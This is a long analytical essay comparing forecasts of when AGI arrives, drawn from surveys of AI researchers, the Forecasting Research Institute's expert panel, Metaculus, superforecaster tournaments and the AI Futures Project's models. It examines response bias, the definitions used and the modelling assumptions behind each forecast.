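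The complaint about privileged access is stronger. Publishing a paper on computer vision doesn't obviously help anyone predict when machines will be able to do every task. This matters a great deal if the 2047 date is used to show that the executives are wrong. It matters less for measuring the gap between executives and researchers, because the gap is a difference in belief and would exist even if both groups were bad at forecasting.

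It is also doubtful that people outside AI companies expect more of the technology than people inside them. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The UCL team, which gives a financial stake as a reason for scepticism, would presumably reply that Anthropic's staff have one. Not all of the staff are researchers, and being able to make a Nobel-level discovery is much less demanding than HLMI, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 2047 date.

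### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey didn't take part. If their views differ from those of respondents, the published dates could be badly off. Suppose respondents on average gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and nonrespondents would have given it 40%. The average for everyone contacted would then be about 42%, because nonrespondents outnumbered respondents by almost six to one.

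At least one prominent researcher declined to take part because of his opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and objected that many of them took the perspective of people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. Grace knows of a few similar cases. In 2024 she gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve used it, too few to support an estimate, and two of them said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research.

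Most of her evidence against serious bias concerns the survey's questions about extinction. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster is 5% both among all respondents and among those who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the 5% figure isn't due to people who were already very worried about AI. It is only indirect evidence about bias in the forecast dates, since excitement about AI could draw people to the survey as easily as fear of it.

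The most useful check on the dates is to compare the people who answered with those who didn't. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than others. Correcting for this would make the 2047 date earlier and closer to the executives' dates. Women were about 66% as likely as average to take part, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, and the difference Grace reports is that they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

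Critics and defenders also disagree about how the response rate compares with other surveys. Grace gives 15% for her survey and 4% for UCL's, while the UCL team reports 7.6% for its own. Comparing the same stages of the two surveys removes most of the disagreement.

| | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Began the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
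| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | not comparable | 4.3% |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Who was eligible | authors at six leading AI venues | authors of AI preprints, 2020 to early 2024 |

AI Impacts did better at every comparable stage, probably in part because it paid participants. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. By that standard 15% is respectable, though still low enough for a large bias to be possible.

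The late 2024 round may have had a lower response rate. Grace mentions that "tens of thousands" of people received a link for explaining why they declined to take part. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 respondents were at most about 8% of those invited.

A falling response rate makes it especially hard to compare surveys over time. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a 2024 post about the results, argued that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the absolute figures, since the same people answer both questions. That argument applies to changes between survey rounds only if similar people decline to take part each time. If participation halves, sceptics may have dropped out at a higher rate than enthusiasts, or the reverse, and the average predicted date would shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

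### How old the answers are

Nobody surveyed by AI Impacts or the UCL team had seen a model released in 2025 or 2026. The 2047 forecast is now more than three years old, and even the late 2024 answers were over a year old when AI Impacts published them. Grace says the process is slow and costly, and her team has previously released results well before the journal version.

The passage of time alone should have pushed the researchers' dates later. Someone who agreed with the average curve in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If they have since learned only that it didn't, they would spread that 10% proportionally over the remaining possibilities. Their 50% date would then move to the year in which the old curve reached 55%, somewhat after 2047. If researchers now give an earlier date, either AI has progressed faster than they expected or different people are answering.

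There are good reasons to expect an earlier date. According to VentureBeat, the 2023 respondents thought AI was 27 years away from solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That forecast has already turned out to be far too long. But the error doesn't show how far the date for HLMI should move, because HLMI covers every task, including physical work.

Surveys from 2026 only partly fill the gap. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show when they expect AGI, since someone who expects it in 2029 could want a slowdown, as could someone who expects it in 2045 and thinks making it safe will take twenty years.

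*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, asked national security practitioners when AGI would arrive. The median respondent's best guess was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. That best guess is fifteen years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI, and the range is much narrower. The comparison can't show that practitioners are more bullish than AI researchers, because they were asked about a different event and answered about three years later, when they may have seen better models.

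The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent estimates from AI scientists, collected in April and May 2026. It also asks industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters the same questions.

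## A panel that asks company staff, academics and forecasters the same questions

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025, asks people inside and outside the AI industry the same questions in the same month. If industry staff still give earlier dates than everyone else, differences in wording or timing are unlikely to be the reason.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. The institute wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, and found them through citation counts, conference papers, contributor lists for large AI models, think-tank staff pages and recommendations from other panellists.

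| Group | Experts on the panel | Share of the institute's list who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 8.5% |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 3.5% |
| Economists | 68 | 8.5% |
| AI policy researchers | 119 | 10.9% |

(The head counts go by current employer, and the percentages by the group in which the institute first listed each person.)

"AI industry" is a broad category. Only 20 of the 76 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work for other large model developers or heavily funded AI companies, or have contributed to leading models. Most of the rest joined the panel by other routes, such as a recommendation or a well-cited academic paper.

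Company staff were also the hardest to recruit. People at the ten labs behind the most compute-intensive models made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Many members of the movement worry about AI risk. The institute corrects for both imbalances by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and reports that this barely changes its main results. But weighting assumes that the lab employees who didn't answer think like those who did, and nobody knows whether they do.

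The panel also includes 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, and about 1,400 members of the American public. At least 264 of the experts and superforecasters who answered the first survey also completed the eighth.

Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the institute adds prizes under a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. This is an advantage over surveys that pay only for taking part. The prizes are a much weaker incentive on questions about AGI, because a panellist who says 2050 won't learn for decades whether she earned one.

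### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

The experts' median date of 2050 comes from Wave 8 of the panel, run in April and May 2026, and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Like the experts, superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but their median date was slightly earlier, at 2047. The two dates are notably close given that the institute picked the experts for their knowledge of the field and the superforecasters for their accuracy on unrelated questions. However, both groups read much the same public evidence and could be misled by the same gaps in it.

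The definition is demanding because AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so it arrives only when AI passes that level in the last of them. A system that beat nearly all programmers, accountants and lawyers but did badly as a therapist wouldn't count. However, the institute fixed the standard at 2025 performance, so professionals who get better by using AI don't raise it.

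It is also somewhat unclear which definition the dates refer to. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher bar for skill than the longer definition, but it has no cost limit and doesn't refer to every occupation. The longer definition lists specific criteria and appears next to the results, so panellists presumably used that one.

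The question asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so they were in effect forecasting a vote. A vote has the advantage of giving a definite answer when there is no way to measure AGI directly. Greg Brockman believes AGI has already arrived, but that doesn't settle the question unless most of the panel comes to agree.

Convincing a majority might take a few months if the evidence were overwhelming, or several years if experts argued about a few occupations that are hard to automate. Executives' dates don't include this delay. The institute has also planned only about three years of surveys, so anyone who answers 2050 has to imagine a panel that may not exist by then.

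Two other Wave 8 questions help to interpret the AGI date. One asked about AI models' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on a benchmark run by the AI evaluator METR, while superforecasters said 2028. Progress was already outpacing the panel's shorter-range forecasts before the survey closed.

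The experts therefore expect about twenty years to pass between a model that can do a day's programming and AGI. Much of their disagreement with company heads seems to be about the length of that gap. An executive who expects AGI by 2029 must think either that models will do day-long programming tasks before 2030, or that they will take on other occupations and longer projects, at lower cost, almost immediately afterwards.

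The other question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", and the institute's examples include the Industrial Revolution, so this question is the closest in LEAP to a forecast of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave just under 32%.

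Experts give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, once the possibility that it never arrives is included. Taken literally, these figures mean experts think AI is more likely to match the Industrial Revolution by 2040 than to become AGI by around then. This may be because AI can transform the economy without mastering every occupation. But the Industrial Revolution figure is an average, which a minority with very high probabilities can pull up, while the AGI figure comes from medians.

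### Converting the conditional dates

The experts' forecasts of a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 are conditional on it arriving before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers those figures to 20%, 40% and 60%.

The unconditional median is the year the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% (2050) and 75% (2065), so a straight line between the two dates gives about 2057. A lognormal curve fitted to the three dates gives almost the same answer. The same method puts the superforecasters' unconditional median at about 2053, if their forecasts are spread out like the experts'.

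This treats the group medians as if they were one person's forecast, which can give the wrong answer. For example, three experts might give AGI a 100%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 25%.

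The error disappears if the experts who are surest that AGI will arrive are also the ones who expect it soonest. If the second set of answers is rearranged to 90%, 50% and 20%, the overall chances become 90%, 40% and 10%, and the median is exactly 40%. Real experts probably tend to follow this pattern, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate.

The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates the panel's overall uncertainty. Under the institute's usual method, it reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty and leaves out disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in forecasts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. If the AGI question is similar, including disagreement would roughly double the variance and widen the range from 26 years to about 37.

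### Whether industry staff expect faster progress

LEAP offers the most direct test so far of whether people who work in the AI industry expect faster progress than other experts do. Its first three waves, run in the second half of 2025, produced 68 forecasts for which either a higher or a lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Comparing each pair of the four expert groups on each forecast gives 408 comparisons. Murphy and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. They conclude that the four groups predict largely similar futures, which casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are optimists and economists are sceptics.

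With about 70 people in each group, a single comparison can easily miss a real difference. The gap between experts and the public is a useful yardstick. If you pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert predicts faster progress about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. If industry staff differed from another expert group by that much, perhaps a third of comparisons would show a significant difference. Half of the 408 comparisons involve industry, so a gap that size on every question should have produced about 70 significant results among those alone. There were only 32 in total, so industry staff as a group are probably closer to other experts than experts are to the public.

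That is decent evidence about the industry but weaker evidence about the leading companies, whose staff make up only about a quarter of the industry group. If those staff predicted faster progress than other experts in three out of four random pairings, the industry group as a whole would do so in only about 57%. A difference that small would not show up in most single comparisons, but there should have been more sign of it across all the questions.

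Knowing what an unreleased model can do also wouldn't help much with many of the forecasts, which were about electricity use, drug sales, robotaxi rides and investment. It would presumably help more with AGI, but the institute's Wave 8 summary combines industry staff and academics into one set of expert dates. Ordinary employees also may not know what a chief executive knows.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a companion survey, compared AI company employees, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found that differences between the groups were small next to the disagreement within each group. This supports the LEAP result only slightly, because the industry sample was just 27 people.

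The LEAP result is compatible with the survey in which Anthropic's staff were far more likely than US adults to expect a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030. That survey compared one company with the public, and LEAP's experts also expect more from AI than the public does. Anthropic may also be unusual among AI companies.

### The comparison with company heads

Murphy and colleagues also compare the panel's forecasts with public statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis. They say these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, and conclude that the median expert expects much slower progress. They acknowledge that none of the leaders' claims directly matches a LEAP question.

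The summary doesn't fit all of the leaders. The same paper quotes Hassabis as saying in August 2025 that AGI would arrive "maybe in the next five to 10 years", possibly at the lower end. That means 2030 to 2035, which is outside the range and later than the three to five years he gave elsewhere that year.

The paper compares predictions about jobs. The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% the recent trend implied. A quarter of the experts expected it to fall by 4% or more. Musk, by contrast, had endorsed an X user's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Amodei had said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

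The gap with Musk is very large, but job forecasts are a poor guide to what people think AI will be able to do. An expert could accept Amodei's date for powerful AI and still think employers would take a decade to reorganise around it. Some panellists argued along these lines, and one pointed out that a bottleneck matters more when everything around it speeds up, as a crowded canal would if global shipping boomed. Karger and colleagues similarly found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

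The paper also contrasts Amodei's prediction of Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027 with the panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Murphy and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what Amodei's prediction implied for these problems, since many Nobel Prize winners couldn't solve one.

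### The dispute over the scenario question

In Wave 1, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The original paper reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

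Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and handles half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level had no slower scenario to choose. The institute replied that panellists were choosing the *best match*, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario.

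The "best match" wording makes the answers logically complete, but the scenarios can still influence people. A panellist who sees this much progress labelled "slow" may well conclude that sensible people expect more.

The other objection was more damaging because it was about what the numbers meant. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, compared this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving them a 55% chance of winning.

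The probability a panellist gives to rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". She might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect the panel to be nearly unanimous either way. The most likely outcome is then that almost nobody chooses "rapid", so she might answer 3%. Another panellist might give it a 5% chance but answer 25%, because she thinks a quarter of her colleagues are easily impressed and will choose "rapid" regardless. The second panellist would look much more bullish than the first, although she thinks rapid progress is less likely.

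The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. According to the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world is closest to the rapid scenario, and 28% to say the slow one. That describes the question accurately, but some people probably gave their own probability of the rapid scenario without noticing the difference. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to two questions, and is weak evidence about how many experts agree with company heads.

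Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist in their survey gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. The equivalent figure from LEAP's Wave 1 was 72%, although the people and the dates were different.

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on a future vote, but it doesn't have this flaw because the institute asked for the chance that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability. Other weaknesses of expert forecasts still apply. In Wave 4, for example, the median expert forecast a score for 2030 on a hard coding benchmark, and a new model soon matched it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

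## Forecasting platforms, superforecasters and explicit models

The superforecasters on the LEAP panel put AGI at 2047, but many other professional and amateur AI forecasters expect it much sooner. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, participants in a survey by the website AI Digest and staff of the AI Futures Project mostly give dates around 2030 or earlier, close to the company heads' dates. None of these groups sells AI, so their forecasts seem to support the executives independently, though how much depends on who the forecasters are and what they are predicting.

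### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast on the site. On a question about a date, each person draws a probability curve over the possible dates and can change it at any time. The site combines the curves into a "community prediction", which Metaculus describes as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

The community prediction is a median, which limits the influence of one extreme forecaster but still depends on who takes part. In a yes-or-no example on the site's help page, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins the next day with 20%, and the prediction falls to 60%. When Bailey later withdraws, it falls to 50%, although Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts.

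Metaculus collects forecasts without any buying or selling, though people often call it a prediction market. In a market, a trader who is sure the price is wrong can bet heavily and move it. Metaculus gives a forecast from someone who has studied AI for a year no more weight than one made the same day by someone who spent two minutes on the question. If the predicted date doesn't move for a month, that may only mean that few people looked at the question.

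Until November 2024 the site also calculated a forecast that gave more weight to people with good records. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighting made almost no difference to the error score, which was 0.107 with it and 0.108 without it (lower is better).

### The two questions about general AI

The easier of the site's two main AGI questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. One system has to do all of the following:

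- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

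The question about "general" AI has a tougher Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting question that copies the criteria, describes a two-hour conversation in which both sides can send text, images and audio and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also use a robot to assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in dozens of academic subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer would settle the question. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts would vote.

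The median date on Metaculus for weakly general AI is 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the combined forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median is 8 November 2030 and the middle half runs from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people have contributed to the first forecast and about 1,900 to the second.

These figures come from a copy of the site stored in October 2026, but the forecasts date from between mid-May and late July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. A copy from 26 July shows the same forecast dates to the day, which would be very unlikely if the forecasts were still being updated. The October copy also gives the result of a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May, so the forecasts are no older than mid-May. They probably date from after 20 June, when a stored copy of Metaculus still showed later forecast dates.

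Neither question requires the system to be good at a job. An AI could pass every test for general AI and still be unable to run an accounts department for a month, so it wouldn't be AGI as LEAP defines it. Conversely, an AI that outperformed professionals in every office occupation might fail to build the model car. But the Metaculus definition is probably easier to meet overall, because it has no cost limit and doesn't require a commercial product.

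### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project's tournaments and the other 89 were experts on AI or other catastrophic risks.

The participants worked in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Few of them gave a date for advanced AI: at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts, including nine AI specialists.

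The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up survey conducted between November 2022 and February 2023. It had more respondents, but they were offered no reward for accuracy.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests (median date) | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
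| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

The four tests in the first row were a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming and *Montezuma's Revenge*. None involved a robot, although accounts of the tournament sometimes mistakenly include one.

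The superforecasters gave the four-test system a 50% chance by 2060, but gave AI that could replace human labour only a 13% chance by 2070. The two groups of respondents weren't identical, but most of the difference is probably due to their forecasting different events, since a superforecaster could expect a machine to pass for a human in conversation but doubt that it would replace a plumber.

The teams also wrote down why they disagreed. Members who forecast early dates tended to extrapolate from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Those who forecast late dates pointed out that AI was about 75 years old and had a long history of optimistic predictions that overlooked obstacles.

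The institute then put some of the superforecasters' answers into a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Cotra's inputs gave about a 46% chance that this would happen by 2050, while the superforecasters' gave about 20%. The institute kept her estimate of how much computing transformative AI needs, so the difference came from other inputs, such as how quickly computing gets cheaper and how much developers spend on it. Many of the superforecasters may therefore have expected AGI to arrive late partly because they expected AI investment to grow slowly.

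### Samotsvety and the AI Digest survey

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who had done well in online competitions. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the first two figures gives a median of about 2042. The group defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts on various topics.

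Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The two groups were forecasting different events, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, but neither seems enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. Both groups had good records, so people who forecast elections and wars accurately can evidently still disagree about AGI.

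Most questions in AI Digest's survey covered outcomes within a year, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, but the survey also produced the 2030 median for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. A third of its 413 forecasters answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The 2030 estimate is therefore nearly two years old, and it comes from people interested enough in AI to spend time predicting benchmarks.

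The AI Futures Project notes that the group was about right on benchmarks and suggests that, taken naively, this means human-level AI is on track for 2030. But participants who expected it after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the same reasoning would also support the later dates.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates dates by simulating how AI companies improve their models, rather than by asking people. The first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is much less demanding than AGI because the AI only has to write software.

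The simulation has five main steps:

1. It expresses AI capability as *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.
2. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, the length of software task that models can complete, until they reached a threshold chosen by the forecaster.
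3. It projects how fast the leading company's computing power and workforce will grow, allowing for limits on chips, money, energy and recruitment.
4. It feeds automation back into research. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, so researchers can set up experiments faster and software efficiency improves sooner. Two things limit the speed-up: ideas get harder to find, and experiments need computing power as well as code.
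5. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a range of dates.

The model then estimates how long AI will take to acquire *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. An AI with both coding ability and the taste of the best human researcher is a superhuman AI researcher. It could replace the company's human researchers, and progress might then speed up sharply.

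But the model doesn't assume a runaway acceleration. In the median case of the December 2025 version, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead.

### The trouble with time horizons

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo has asked whether one month at an 80% success rate would be enough or 100 years would be needed. If horizons double every four months, going from one month to 100 years takes about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

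Whether the trend speeds up or slows down may matter even more. Suppose the horizon has to double eight more times and the next doubling takes four months. At a constant pace, the eight doublings take 32 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 46. In the accelerating case, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times add up to a finite total (4 ÷ 0.1).

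The AI Futures Project's main argument for acceleration is that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite. The argument doesn't show when the acceleration will become noticeable.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because changing the single number that controls the acceleration could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model doesn't use time horizons or treat coding and research taste as separate skills. Its later date is still close to the executives' range.

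The measurements are also sparsest for long tasks, which matter most to the forecast. In January 2026, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of its test tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but that is still a small base for extrapolating to tasks that would take months or years.

### Adding measured speed-ups and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate.

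Kokotajlo estimated a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. The table varies only that number and keeps Kokotajlo's other two fixed.

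| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | low end of METR's study | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | high end of METR's study | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Even so, the dates in the table span less than three years, while the disputed time-horizon number could produce a span of two decades.

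The revenue method assumes that revenue rises exponentially with AI capability. The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters expect this growth to slow, and each guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when the Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

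Each forecaster weights the three methods, runs the model and then adjusts the result by hand. In August their forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

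All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a forecaster who thought governments might slow it down would give later dates. The adjustments by hand can be large. Halstead got a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, but he thought this was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. Lifland and colleagues call this somewhat encouraging, but concede they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views. The three methods also use the same projections of computing power and staff, so an error in those would affect every date. The agreement is a useful check for mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

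In the online discussion *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a critic complains that many crucial inputs to the AI Futures Project's earlier *AI 2027* model were subjective guesses. The group says much the same about its newer model, in which only some inputs rest on data. It argues that a model lets other people see and change the guesses. This is an advantage over giving only a date, but a median of "November 2027" still depends on those guesses and shouldn't be read as accurate to the month.

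### Why these dates are closer to the executives'

The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. Lee's Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares LEAP and the AI Futures Project with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*. The report's last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. LEAP defines AGI and puts it at 2050, and the AI Futures Project's headline date is for automated coding. Someone who saw only the years might think the AI Futures Project and Benaich agreed, though they could be forecasting very different events.

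Differences between the questions don't explain the whole gap, however, because the forecasters themselves also disagreed widely. On 31 October 2022, the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' date for the four-test system. The two definitions were very similar, and the Metaculus one was arguably harder to meet because it required a robot.

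Metaculus lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects, and one of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. The site probably attracts people who already think AGI is important and near. The critic in the online discussion argues that most AI experts reject the effective altruism community's views on AGI, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. But the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were also, on average, far from the critic's view.

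Links to effective altruism can't be the full explanation either, because people with those links are also over-represented on LEAP's panel, which gives much later dates. Interest in AI can also make people better informed. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did.

The forecasters also influence one another. The AI Futures Project helped AI Digest design its 2026 survey, and its staff took part in the 2025 survey. Lifland had been a member of Samotsvety. Some teams in the 2022 tournament cited the Metaculus forecasts and Cotra's dates as reasons to expect AGI sooner. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

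Some of the evidence comes from the AI companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) draws on experience at OpenAI and opens by citing the forecasts of three company heads. The uplift estimates rely partly on Anthropic's staff survey. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that some private information made him expect AGI sooner. If company staff overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, that mistake could make both the executives' and the AI Futures Project's forecasts too early.

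Forecasters also disagree substantively about what happens after AI learns to code. LEAP's superforecasters expect nearly two decades between AI completing day-long software tasks and AGI. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, about a year after his median for the Automated Coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has since moved the group's dates earlier. A superhuman AI researcher isn't AGI either, but Kokotajlo expects it to speed up the search for whatever is still missing. The superforecasters' dates imply that this acceleration will be weak, or that AI will take a long time to master the remaining occupations despite it.

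## Reports by governments and expert panels

Official reports on the future of AI seldom give a median date for AGI. Most of those published since late 2025 either measure what AI can do now or describe several possible futures without giving probabilities for them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The second edition of the resulting report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text.

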